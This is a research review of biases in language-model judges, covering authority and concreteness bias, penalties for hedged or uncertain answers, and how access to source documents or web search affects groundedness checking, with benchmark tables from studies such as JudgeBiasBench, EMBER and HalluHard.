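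Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separate authority bias from concreteness bias in a test called JudgeBiasBench. They define authority bias as a preference for answers with citations or authoritative references, whether or not the answers are correct. Concreteness bias is a preference for answers with other specific details, such as numerical values and complex terminology. Their examples are wrong answers to the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger. The example for authority bias appeals to the "*Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4)", and the one for concreteness bias states that 0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90.

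They also separate bias from incompetence. A judge might pick the wrong answer to a sum because it can't do the sum, with or without a citation. So they first record which pairs the judge gets right, then edit the pairs and see how many of those it now gets wrong:

bias sensitivity rate = (pairs right before the edit and wrong after it) ÷ (pairs right before the edit)

The pairs came from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences between two answers. For each bias, the researchers drew 500 pairs in which the rejected answer was no more than twice as long as the preferred one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then edited both answers, removing or weakening the feature in the preferred answer and adding it to the rejected one. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the edited pairs, and the researchers discarded those on which its choice no longer matched the human preference. That left 380 pairs for authority and 362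 for concreteness.

| Judge | Type | Authority | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general-purpose | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2 | general-purpose | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| o4-mini | general-purpose | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general-purpose | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | general-purpose | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | general-purpose | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | general-purpose | 28.2% | 45.5% |
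| Selene 1 Mini | trained as a judge | 21.6% | 25.9% |
| JudgeLM 7B | trained as a judge | 28.9% | 30.7% |
| Auto-J 13B | trained as a judge | about 42% | 75.1% |
| Prometheus 7B | trained as a judge | about 62% | 68.6% |

An invented-looking detail overturned three quarters of Auto-J's correct verdicts and almost none of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The four models trained for judging did worse on both biases than every general-purpose model except GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this training teaches models to rely on surface features that happen to accompany good answers.

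The table also shows that the four trained judges and GPT-3.5 reacted more to detail than to citations, while the other general-purpose models reacted about equally to both or slightly more to citations. Seven reward models, like the trained judges, each reacted more to detail. Their rates ranged from 3.5% to 12.4% for authority and from 7.8% to 38.2% for concreteness.

The lowest rates are hard to tell apart from noise because JudgeBiasBench doesn't rerun the unedited prompts to measure how often verdicts change by chance. Counting changes in both directions gives a rough check. Across all twelve biases, the edits turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts into wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts into correct ones, a net accuracy loss of about 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a net loss of more than 21 points.

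The way the researchers built the test could push its rates in either direction. They discarded pairs whose edits made Gemini 2.5 Pro depart from the human preference. This removed many of the edits most likely to mislead a strong judge, so the rates for strong judges are probably too low. The rates could also be too high, because removing specific detail from a good answer may make it worse, and a judge that switched its choice because the better answer had lost a useful number would count as biased. Two doctoral students checked 12 edited pairs for each of the two biases and found that the better answer was still better in all of them, but their instructions told them never to count the edited feature as a reason to prefer an answer. The researchers also didn't label the added details as true or false, so the test measures how judges react to detail in the worse answer, whether or not that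 detail is fabricated.

### Training a judge to resist the cue

To counter the bias, Zhou and colleagues train judges on examples where the bad answer has the attractive feature. They took ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that looked plausible, contained subtle errors and emphasized one of the biasing features. GPT-4o then checked that the preferred answer was still better, which eliminated 11.9% of the new examples.

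Judges that write out a verdict were trained in two stages. They first learned to imitate GPT-4o's worked judgments, 100 for each bias. Reinforcement learning then gave them a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the output format. Reward models instead learned to score the preferred answer above several rejected ones at once, including the biased ones.

Across all twelve biases, Qwen2.5 7B's sensitivity fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same two-stage training without the biased examples lowered it only to 20.7%, and Park and colleagues' counterexamples, with simpler training, lowered it to 20.5%. The sensitivity of a reward model built on the same base fell from 33.3% with standard training to 12.2%. Accuracy was modestly lower on JudgeBench, a general test of judging ability, where the written-verdict judge agreed with the correct label 49.7% of the time,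 against 53.4% for the version trained without biased examples.

The training may have overcorrected, teaching Qwen2.5 7B to penalize misleading features rather than ignore them. Before training, the model picked the better answer in 71.8% of unedited pairs and 61.4% of pairs edited to add these features. After training, it did so in 72.1% of unedited pairs and 77.4% of edited ones. A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. Discarding difficult pairs could explain some of the trained model's higher accuracy on edited pairs, though the edits still made the untrained judges less accurate.

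A more likely explanation is that the judge learned to penalize citations and specific details whether or not they are accurate. In the authority and concreteness tests, the added citation or detail is always in the worse answer, so a judge could score perfectly by rejecting whichever answer has more of it. Such a judge would be useless for evaluating groundedness. It might mark down the true answer A about drug D for its real trial report and its figure of 31 of 220 patients, the same kinds of features that make B suspicious.

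### Judges released in 2026

Lukassen and colleagues' design can catch this kind of overcorrection. They reused Ye and colleagues' questions and fake citations but shuffled the order of the answers and added 450 prompts with the citation on the better answer. A judge that trusts fake citations should make more mistakes when the citation is on the worse answer, while one that distrusts them should make more when it is on the better answer. They call a judge biased only if they can be reasonably confident that adding the citation changes at least 5 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt would.

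They tested seven language models, including five from 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B). They compared these with eight "typed decision models", a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. Each typed decision model showed bias in three to eight of the twelve tests. As a group, they were more biased overall than the 2026 language models, which also hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. The overall results cover cues as different as emotional tone, claimed popularity and the name of a famous model, so they are only weak evidence about fake citations. They fit the trend in the older studies, in which the stronger general-purpose models were harder to mislead.

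That trend may partly reflect the tests. A model from 2024 wrote all of Lukassen and colleagues' fake citations, for a fixed set of questions. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) instead searched for weaknesses, using a "teacher" model that edits wrong answers, studies the judge's explanations when it wrongly accepts them, proposes new biases, and keeps those that raise the judge's error rate on a separate test. They used this method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, on which four of five strong judges did no better than guessing. The benchmark mixes many kinds of bias, so it doesn't measure how often invented detail in particular misleads judges. But it does show that a judge can resist one set of misleading answers and still fail on another designed to exploit it.

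### When the citation is in the question

AuthorityBench, a benchmark from *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026), puts a claim and a citation in the prompt and examines the model's own answer, so it does not test models as judges. It is relevant here because it pairs both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations, which the judge studies do not do.

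The researchers drew 110,282 claims from datasets on general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and built 220,564 prompts from them. They tested seven models, four of them on a balanced subset of 15,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen3 8B, received the correct label for each claim and marked whether the tested model's answer contained a hallucination. On a sample of 1,500 answers, it agreed well with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

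Fabricated citations did the most harm on true claims, where they raised hallucination rates in all seven models, including by 22 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 3 for DeepSeek V3.2. If models simply trusted citations, the most harm should have been on false claims. On those claims, a fabricated citation lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, raised it somewhat for three others, and made no clear difference for DeepSeek V3.2. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the same citation makes some models more suspicious and others more trusting.

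Suspicion of the fake sources would explain why they led models to deny true claims. But the grader gave only a yes-or-no label, so it may have marked an answer as hallucinated when the model was disputing the source rather than the claim. Half of the citations also came from a different field than the claim, which would give a careful reader reason for doubt. For example, with legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated 7% of the time when the citation was also legal and 36% when it came from another field.

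An invented citation to an obscure journal had about the same effect as one to a leading journal. Nobody has shown that this holds for judges, which assess someone else's answer instead of responding to a claim. If it does, "authority bias" would be a poor name for the effect of fake references, because judges would be reacting more to the presence of a source than to its prestige.

### The missing test on a groundedness rubric

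No published experiment seems to have taken a groundedness rubric like the one from Wells Fargo, added invented figures or sources to an answer, and measured how much the score changed. The closest results come from studies of judges that check support, and those studies did not vary the amount of detail. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that judges of citations accept claims that the cited passage does not warrant. Li and colleagues reported a similar pattern in Gemini 2.0 Flash's top scores for long, partly ungrounded answers, but length alone could explain those scores. The web-searching judge in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* was more often too strict than too lenient. It was wrong about 12 of the 60 citations it called fabricated and 2 of the 45 it accepted after a lookup had failed to confirm them.

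It is hard to guess whether the effect would be larger or smaller on a groundedness rubric. The judge is instructed to consider only support and can usually look for the invented figure in supplied documents, which should reduce the effect. But a judge looking for evidence may pay more attention to a citation than one choosing the more helpful answer, and it has no second answer to compare with the first.

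Pairwise results also don't show how many points a fabrication adds to a score. Either a small or a large rise in one answer's score can flip a verdict, but in the example of the two systems, the gap between them depended on the size of the score difference. Reward models provide partial evidence because they score each answer separately. In all seven that Zhou and colleagues tested, the edits narrowed the average gap between the better and the worse answer, in one case from 2.64 points to 1.44. Biasing features can therefore change individual scores as well as choices. However, those averages pool nine features, including length and flattery, and the scores measure general preference rather than groundedness.

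The biggest omission is the comparison people worry about most, between a specific fabrication and an honest hedged answer. Most of these experiments compare the embellished answer with a better answer, which may be fully confident. Only Park and colleagues' 13 empty-reference items deliberately compare an invention with an admission that something was missing.

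## Whether judges penalise honest uncertainty

An invented answer can outscore an honest one because the judge gives too much credit for invented detail or deducts too much for admitted doubt. In the example of the two systems, either fault could produce the 1.5-point gap between fabrications and hedges. The effect of doubt is easier to test than the effect of detail, because a researcher can add "I'm not sure" to an answer without changing anything else.

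### Three kinds of hedging

People use the word "hedging" for three different things:

- A hedged guess gives an answer and attaches doubt to it: "About 14%, but I'm not sure."
- An admission of ignorance gives no answer and says so, as answer C does.
- An evasive answer, such as D, gives no real answer and doesn't say so.

The hedged guess makes the same supported claim as answer A, so a groundedness judge should score it about as high.

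Nearly all the experiments test hedged guesses. Their results may not apply to "I don't know", because a judge that accepts a correct figure followed by "but I'm not sure" could still fail an answer with no figure.

### EMBER

The main benchmark for hedged guesses is EMBER, which Lee and colleagues introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (October 2024). The judges tested on it are now old. The researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, had given to trivia and search questions. People had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o then wrote two new versions of each answer, one with a phrase of certainty ("I am confident") and one with a phrase of doubt ("I'm not sure"), using the 20 phrases of each type that language models produce most often. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer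 to be graded, and said whether the graded answer was correct with only a "yes" or "no".

A second part has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect response. Each response comes in plain, certain and doubtful versions, which gives nine possible pairs per instruction. The judge had to pick the correct response, this time without a reference.

The table gives the share of correct verdicts. The first four columns of figures cover GPT-4's 844 correct and 156 incorrect answers. In the last column, only the correct response expresses doubt.

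| Judge | Correct answers, plain | Correct answers, with doubt | Incorrect answers, plain | Incorrect answers, with doubt | Pairs, both plain | Pairs, doubt on the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
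| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favored hedged answers, but this looks like a mistake. Their separate results for the two question sets average to the figures above, and their combined table seems to have swapped the columns for correct and incorrect answers.

Llama 3 8B failed more than half of the correct answers when they expressed doubt, even though it was given the reference answer. How sure the writer sounds doesn't affect whether "Watson and Crick" matches a reference that lists Watson and Crick. The judge also failed far more of the incorrect answers when they expressed doubt, so a test on incorrect answers alone would have suggested that hedging made it more accurate. Hedging mostly made the judge stricter on both kinds of answer. The gap between its pass rates for correct and incorrect answers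 changed much less, from 42 points to 35.

Giving the other judges a reference did not reliably prevent the penalty either. When answers expressed doubt, Llama 3 70B lost 3 points with a reference and 16.5 without one, while GPT-4o lost 19 with a reference and 5 without. The penalty also depended on which system had written the answers. GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on New Bing's correct answers.

Phrases of certainty also usually lowered a judge's verdicts on correct answers by a few points, and plain statements did best. So in this test at least, a fabrication like B would not have benefited from a bolder tone.

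One objection is that some of the phrases do more than add doubt. "Seems unlikely" made up 6.7% of them and "I don't know" 4.4%, and an answer that says something "seems unlikely" may be denying it. If a judge rightly failed every answer with either phrase, its score would fall by about 11 points. That could explain all of Llama 3 70B's loss with a reference and a good part of GPT-4o's, but not Llama 3 8B's.

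The human results suggest a smaller problem. Nine people judged a sample of 100 answers, with three people assigned to each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both the plain and the certain answers, and 87.0% on the doubtful ones. By comparison, Llama 3 8B's overall accuracy on GPT-4's answers fell from about 87% to about 54%. A sample of 100 could miss a small human bias, but it would be unlikely to miss a fall as large as Llama 3 8B's. The raters did agree with each other somewhat less on the doubtful versions (a kappa of 0.676, against 0.786 on the plain ones).

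Lee and colleagues also checked whether the penalty could reverse a comparison between two systems. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added doubt to GPT-4o's responses, they won only 22.8% of the time, a net switch to the weaker model in more than a third of comparisons. This test is close to a worst case, because all of GPT-4o's responses expressed doubt and none of GPT-3.5's did. When both responses in an EMBER pair expressed doubt, judging accuracy barely changed.

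### Judges since 2024

The assertiveness test in JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, comes closest to a retest. It uses 351 pairs of answers, edited to make the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7% |
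| GPT-3.5 | 35.3% |
| Four models trained as judges | 26.3% to 68.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 all reacted more to tone than they had to citations or other detail.

On EMBER's pairs with doubt on the correct response, the same measure is 40% for Llama 3 8B, 25% for GPT-3.5 and 6% for GPT-4o. The penalty was therefore much smaller for the strong judges of 2025 than for the weak judges of 2024, but no smaller than it had already been for GPT-4o. This comparison is rough. GPT-3.5, the only judge in both studies, looks worse in the newer one, which suggests that the newer test is harder. The newer test's pairs are often matters of preference instead of right and wrong, and its edits changed both answers at once. In its own example of the bias, the better answer contains no hedge and merely lacks the word "undoubtedly".

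Reasoning models have no clear advantage. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which both reason at length before they answer, did slightly worse than Kimi K2, which doesn't. In an older result from EMBER, asking Llama 3 70B to reason before its verdict cut the penalty from 16.5 points to 7.7 when it judged pairs, but raised it from 3.0 to 13.6 when it had a reference. Perhaps writing out its reasons gave the judge more chances to treat expressed uncertainty as a fault.

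No published study seems to have repeated EMBER on judges released in 2026. The best of them probably impose a small penalty, but this is an extrapolation, and GPT-4o's 19-point loss suggests that results from pairs may not hold for single answers.

The best evidence on the size of the penalty in points comes from job interviews, a different setting. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta et al., 2025) had seven mostly small models score answers to interview questions on a five-point rubric. Each answer had a confident version and a hedged version with the same content. The confident versions averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610. (The abstract gives the reduction as 25.6%, but measured from the confident score it is about 20%.) A penalty of that size would lower a system's mean score by about 0.27 points if it hedged 40% of its answers.

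This study mainly tests hedged guesses, though some of its hedges ("sort of", "kind of") also make the claim vaguer. Its rubric scored job candidates, and an interviewer may reasonably care how a candidate comes across, so part of the score gap may not be an error.

In their written reasons, the judges complained of missing detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. Kharchenko and colleagues take the similar counts as a sign that the two versions were equally detailed. Since the content was supposed to be identical, the difference could also mean that hedged text looks less specific than it is. A judge with a specificity bias would then penalise hedging as a side effect.

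### Whether a hedge is evidence of error

A judge without a reference answer has more reason to mark down a hedged guess than a judge with one. If a model says "I'm not sure" more often when it is wrong, the phrase is evidence that the answer is wrong. EMBER rules this out by adding doubt to correct and incorrect answers alike, but hedging might still be evidence of error in real systems.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets to see whether the models' hedging phrases track their own confidence. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times and taking the share of new answers that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged these confidences over all the sentences in which the model had used a given phrase. If "perhaps" appeared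 in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value would be 0.8.

The phrases had similar values. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. The values also varied between tasks. For GPT-5, a phrase's average value on one dataset differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.11 on the same dataset and by 0.26 on a different one.

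For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the order of the phrases varied considerably between datasets. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.39, or 0.86 when "no hedge" was counted as one of the phrases. A judge may therefore learn a little from the presence of a hedge, but it learns very little from the choice between "perhaps" and "I'm not sure". The study measured confidence rather than accuracy, so it can't establish the right size for a discount. It does suggest that a large one, such as two thirds of a point out of five, would be hard to justify on these grounds.

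### What the rubric tells the judge to do

Neither EMBER's prompts nor the Wells Fargo groundedness prompt included an instruction about uncertainty. A rubric can also create the penalty directly. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of models grading computer science exams, includes a "strict" prompt with instructions to award the "MINIMUM defensible score" for incomplete work and never to give partial credit for a program that doesn't run. A groundedness judge correctly following a similar rule would give C the lowest mark available.

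The same study compared the effects of tone and policy. Replacing "strict" in the prompt with "rigorous" or "fair", while keeping the policy sentences, changed the average grading error by at most 2.15 points in each of five models. Adding both policy sentences to a prompt without them produced an average error of 20 to 26 points in three models. On its own, the sentence about partial credit made two of those three stop grading. Telling a judge to be fair to uncertain answers is therefore unlikely to change its grades much, but giving it a rule for scoring them might.

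A simple warning did little in EMBER, possibly because it had no rule about what score a hedged answer should get. Lee and colleagues told Llama 3 70B that the expressions of certainty or doubt "may be deceiving". The penalty on pairs fell only from 16.5 to 14.2 points, and with a reference it rose from 3.0 to 4.3.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the truthfulness of answers from 1 to 5. Under their rubric, an answer expressing "appropriate uncertainty" is truthful and should score high. Judges must not "penalize a correct answer merely for being cautious, brief, or hedged", or reward "a confidently stated falsehood".

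This is probably the clearest published wording of its kind, but nobody has shown that it works. The study instead tested whether judges change their ratings when shown a discussion that influenced the answer. A model answered a question, read the views of six invented people, and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer with and without those views in the prompt. When all six people were wrong, the models' average support for the wrong answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, rose from 14.2% to 32.6%. Seeing the discussion also changed the judges' ratings of identical answers. Mistral 7B rated answers higher when the six people were right and lower when they were wrong, while GPT-4o and three other judges did the reverse.

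Every rating prompt that lacked a reference included the clause about uncertainty, so there is no version without it to compare. The researchers also did not build a set of hedged answers. Their most relevant result is a check on the rating scale, in which four small open models rated answers the researchers knew to be correct or incorrect.

| | Without the reference | With the reference |
|---|---|---|
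| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Mean rating, correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Mean rating, incorrect answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |

The rubric also changed, from truthfulness to consistency with the reference, so the reference may not account for all of the improvement. Still, without the reference, these judges didn't give a high rating to about a quarter of the correct answers. A judge that can't reliably recognize a correct answer will also struggle to tell whether uncertainty is appropriate, which the clause requires it to do.

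A rubric written for one question can avoid this by naming the uncertainty that deserves credit. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a study of training models with rubrics, includes one for a user who wants a definitive statement about saffron tea and mild depression. An answer gets 7 points for discussing the trial evidence "while preserving uncertainty about treatment effects", and loses 10 for stating that the tea works as well as other antidepressants. Adding "I'm not sure" to the false claim wouldn't earn the 7 points. But someone has to know in advance what is uncertain.

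### Scores that reward saying almost nothing

A rubric that protects cautious answers can easily score them too highly. Under the truthfulness rubric, an answer like D qualifies for a 4 or 5 because it contains no falsehood and misleads nobody. A system that replied "I don't know" to everything might score equally well, since a judge without a reference has no basis for calling the uncertainty inappropriate.

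Metrics based on the share of supported claims have the same weakness in a purer form. The best-known early example is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023 to score biographies written by language models. It splits an answer into small factual claims and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia:

score of an answer = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers, so prompts where it declines to write about someone don't count.

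Suppose a model could make five claims whose probabilities of being supported are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. The expected score of an answer is the average of the probabilities for the claims it includes. The expected score is 0.99 with only the first claim, 0.947 with the first three and 0.848 with all five. Adding a less certain claim always lowers the average, so the best strategy is to state only the safest claim, and making that claim vaguer raises the expected score further.

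Min and colleagues presented FActScore as a measure of precision and reported separately how often each model responded. Ranking systems by the score alone is misleading, because a biography containing only a trivial claim, such as "She was a person", would score 100%.

A vague answer can lose marks in a test of correctness but gain them in a test of groundedness, because the judge compares it with different things. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that graders working from a reference answer can fail to recognise correct answers that are coarser than the reference. If the reference is "May 8, 1994", a grader may mark "in 1994" wrong. A judge with source documents would find support for both answers, so both would get full marks under a support ratio.

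### Answers C and D under these rules

The next table applies four of these scoring rules to the drug D question. The entries are not experimental results; they follow from the wording of the rules, assuming the judge applies them faithfully.

| Rule | "About 14%, but I'm not sure" | C, admits ignorance | D, evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, given the reference "14%" (EMBER's prompt) | Pass | Fail | Fail |
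| Truthfulness from 1 to 5, no reference (Guerra and colleagues) | 5, if the judge believes the figure | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Share of claims that the trial report supports (FActScore's method) | 100% | Left out of the average | About 67% |
| Minimum score for incomplete answers (*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*) | High | Lowest | Lowest |

D gets about 67% in the third row because the trial report should support two of its three claims, that some patients left and that their reasons varied. The third claim is about what happens in most trials, which the report presumably doesn't cover. If D contained only "some patients left early", it would score 100% and tie with A.

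The first and last rules penalise honest uncertainty when the answer gives no figure, and the other two score evasive answers leniently. None of the four ranks C above D, because each checks only whether the claims are supported or whether the question was answered, and gives no credit for saying what is missing.

Experiments say little about how real judges would grade C. EMBER and the later studies tested hedged guesses, so they apply to the first column. For admissions of ignorance, the main evidence is still the handful of empty-reference items. A rubric could separate C from D with specific items in the style of *InfiMed-ORBIT*, such as one point for saying that the dropout figure is missing and another for naming the trial report as the place to look. C would get both points and D would get neither. But C would get them even if the system had the report and hadn't read it, so the judge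 would also need to know what the system had been given.

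## What the judge is able to check

The argument that specificity distorts groundedness scores assumes that the judge often cannot check the details in an answer. Some judges see only the answer, some also get documents, and some can search the web. How a judge can check an invented citation, such as Hallam and Reyes (2019) in answer B, depends on which of these it has access to.

### Only the answer

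A judge that sees only B can check only whether 22% is a believable dropout rate, whether the reference looks normal, and whether anything like it appeared in the judge's training data. A competent fabrication passes the first two tests, so the judge could detect it only by recalling its training data.

A judge working from memory may be better at catching wholly invented sources than false claims about obscure real ones. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models declined to answer more often when the work was invented. They tended to guess about the real ones, perhaps because their training data contained a few traces of them. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but if judges have the same weakness, they would be easiest to fool when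 an answer attributes invented findings to a real but obscure paper.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much less accurate a judge is when it can't see the source. Three judges read 1,100 claims, with and without the document that each claim was supposed to rest on. People had already labelled the claims as supported or unsupported. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. Paying more for the judge made little difference. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their scores without the documents were at most 2.2 points apart.

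However, without the source, the judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, which is not the kind of mistake the argument predicts. On news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. A judge like this wouldn't reward B for its detail, and would probably mark down A and B alike and prefer D, which contains almost nothing to flag.

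The instructions may explain this. The researchers asked for errors and listed the kinds to look for, and on these texts they counted anything their main judge flagged as an error in any of three runs. A judge asked to rate how well supported an answer looks could lean as strongly toward accepting claims as these judges did toward flagging them. If a judge can't tell true details from invented ones, the wording of the prompt may largely determine whether detail raises or lowers the score.

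Checking an answer for internal contradictions doesn't replace checking it against the source, because a consistent answer can still misreport its source. When Kumar and colleagues added a program that looks for contradictions within an answer, false alarms fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of marked errors that the judge found also fell, from 65% to 30%.

Even the user's question can mislead a judge that has no source. On a set of factual questions, the judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and grade the given answer against it. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not fully explain the difference.

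### With the source documents

A judge with the trial report can catch B even if it has no information about Hallam and Reyes, because the report gives the true figure as 14% and mentions neither 22% nor the cited study. Access to the source documents also makes a judge less likely to flag true details wrongly. In Kumar and colleagues' test, it cut the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly flagged from 43% to 15%. The benefit was much smaller in some other tests, where balanced accuracy rose by only 2.5 points on dialogues and 1.1 points on summaries of long documents.

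The judge must also receive the right passages. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the true source lowered false alarms from 12.4 to 7.5 per error-free answer, while another item's source of similar length raised them to 20.9. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the true source did much less harm, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 points. If the retrieval step misses the page with the patient numbers, answer A will look as unsupported as answer B, and the judge will penalise a true detail.

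Surprisingly, giving the judge a good answer to compare with sometimes made it less accurate. On news summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 76.9% when it saw the original article. Adding a correct summary written by a person lowered this to 61.8% and raised the share of correct sentences that it flagged from 31% to 70%. Two good summaries include different facts, so the judge probably treated a true sentence as unsupported if the other summary left it out. Adding a reference answer to a groundedness prompt may therefore cause the judge to reject details that the source supports. But on questions with a single right answer, adding a reference answer to the background text raised the judge's score by about 5 points.

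A judge may also have the right text and not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a study by some of the researchers behind EMBER, gave 13 judges reference answers that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. For one question, the researchers replaced the original answer, the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, with either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or an unrelated person, Joyce John II. The judge had to grade against the reference it received, so if that was Lehmann, it should pass an answer that names Lehmann and fail one that names Buffon.

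The table shows how often the judges did this correctly on SciQ, a set of science questions on which most judges had their largest losses.

| Judge | Original reference | Unrelated wrong reference | Points lost with a plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 22.0 |
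| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.3 |

A judge that graded purely from memory would score zero after the swap, because it would pass the original answer, Buffon, and fail the new one, Lehmann. Most of the lost accuracy came from judges rejecting answers that matched the new reference. A score near 50% therefore suggests that the judge was failing both answers.

When the replacement matched the judge's own wrong answer, the loss almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions. They overruled the reference more when the replacement was a famous person and less when the question was about a fact that changes quickly. This error is therefore an unlikely source of specificity bias. Most judges have no prior information about the dropout rate of drug D, so they are unlikely to overrule the trial report in favour of B. The error is more likely to lower the score of an answer that faithfully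 repeats a surprising result or a misprint about something well known.

Prompting did not reliably fix the problem. On SciQ with unrelated references, firmer instructions cut GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, so the problem is probably small in the strongest current judges, at least for the short factual questions in this test. Lee and colleagues' own results therefore seem to contradict their description of the problem as a fundamental limitation of model judges.

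### HalluHard's search pipeline

When nobody has supplied the source, the judge has to find it. HalluHard, the benchmark from Fan and colleagues, shows how much work this takes. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on coding. Another model writes two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every question in law, research and medicine comes with an instruction to cite sources within the answer, and the judge checks those citations in four steps:

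1. A model extracts individual claims together with the sources that the answer cites for them.
2. A planning model searches for each claim, opening web pages and PDFs, and stops when it has enough evidence or has searched five times.
3. The system selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5 mini decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can run its own searches takes over.

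The claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. For B, the extractor would pick out the 22% figure and its citation. The searches would presumably find no such paper, so the claim would fail and the invented reference would not help B.

For coding, where answers rarely cite sources, the judge instead reads the whole response. It fails the response if it finds an invented package, function or installation command.

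To validate the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched their agreed verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. The students matched each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content. SAFE, an earlier method that reads only the snippets on a search results page, matched their agreed verdict on 81.8% of content. Reading the full text probably helps, although the six-point gap between SAFE and the judge is only seven or eight verdicts on about 120 claims.

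The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had an average hallucination rate of 30.2% across the four areas. Without web search, its rate was 60.0%. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a rate of 38.2% with web search and 53.8% without it. These averages combine two units, because the coding rate counts responses and the others count claims. The models date from late 2025, and the researchers chose questions that would be hard for them.

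The published rates for research questions let us separate bad references from real ones that don't support the claim. The middle column below is the total minus the reference failures.

| System | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported content | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
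| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

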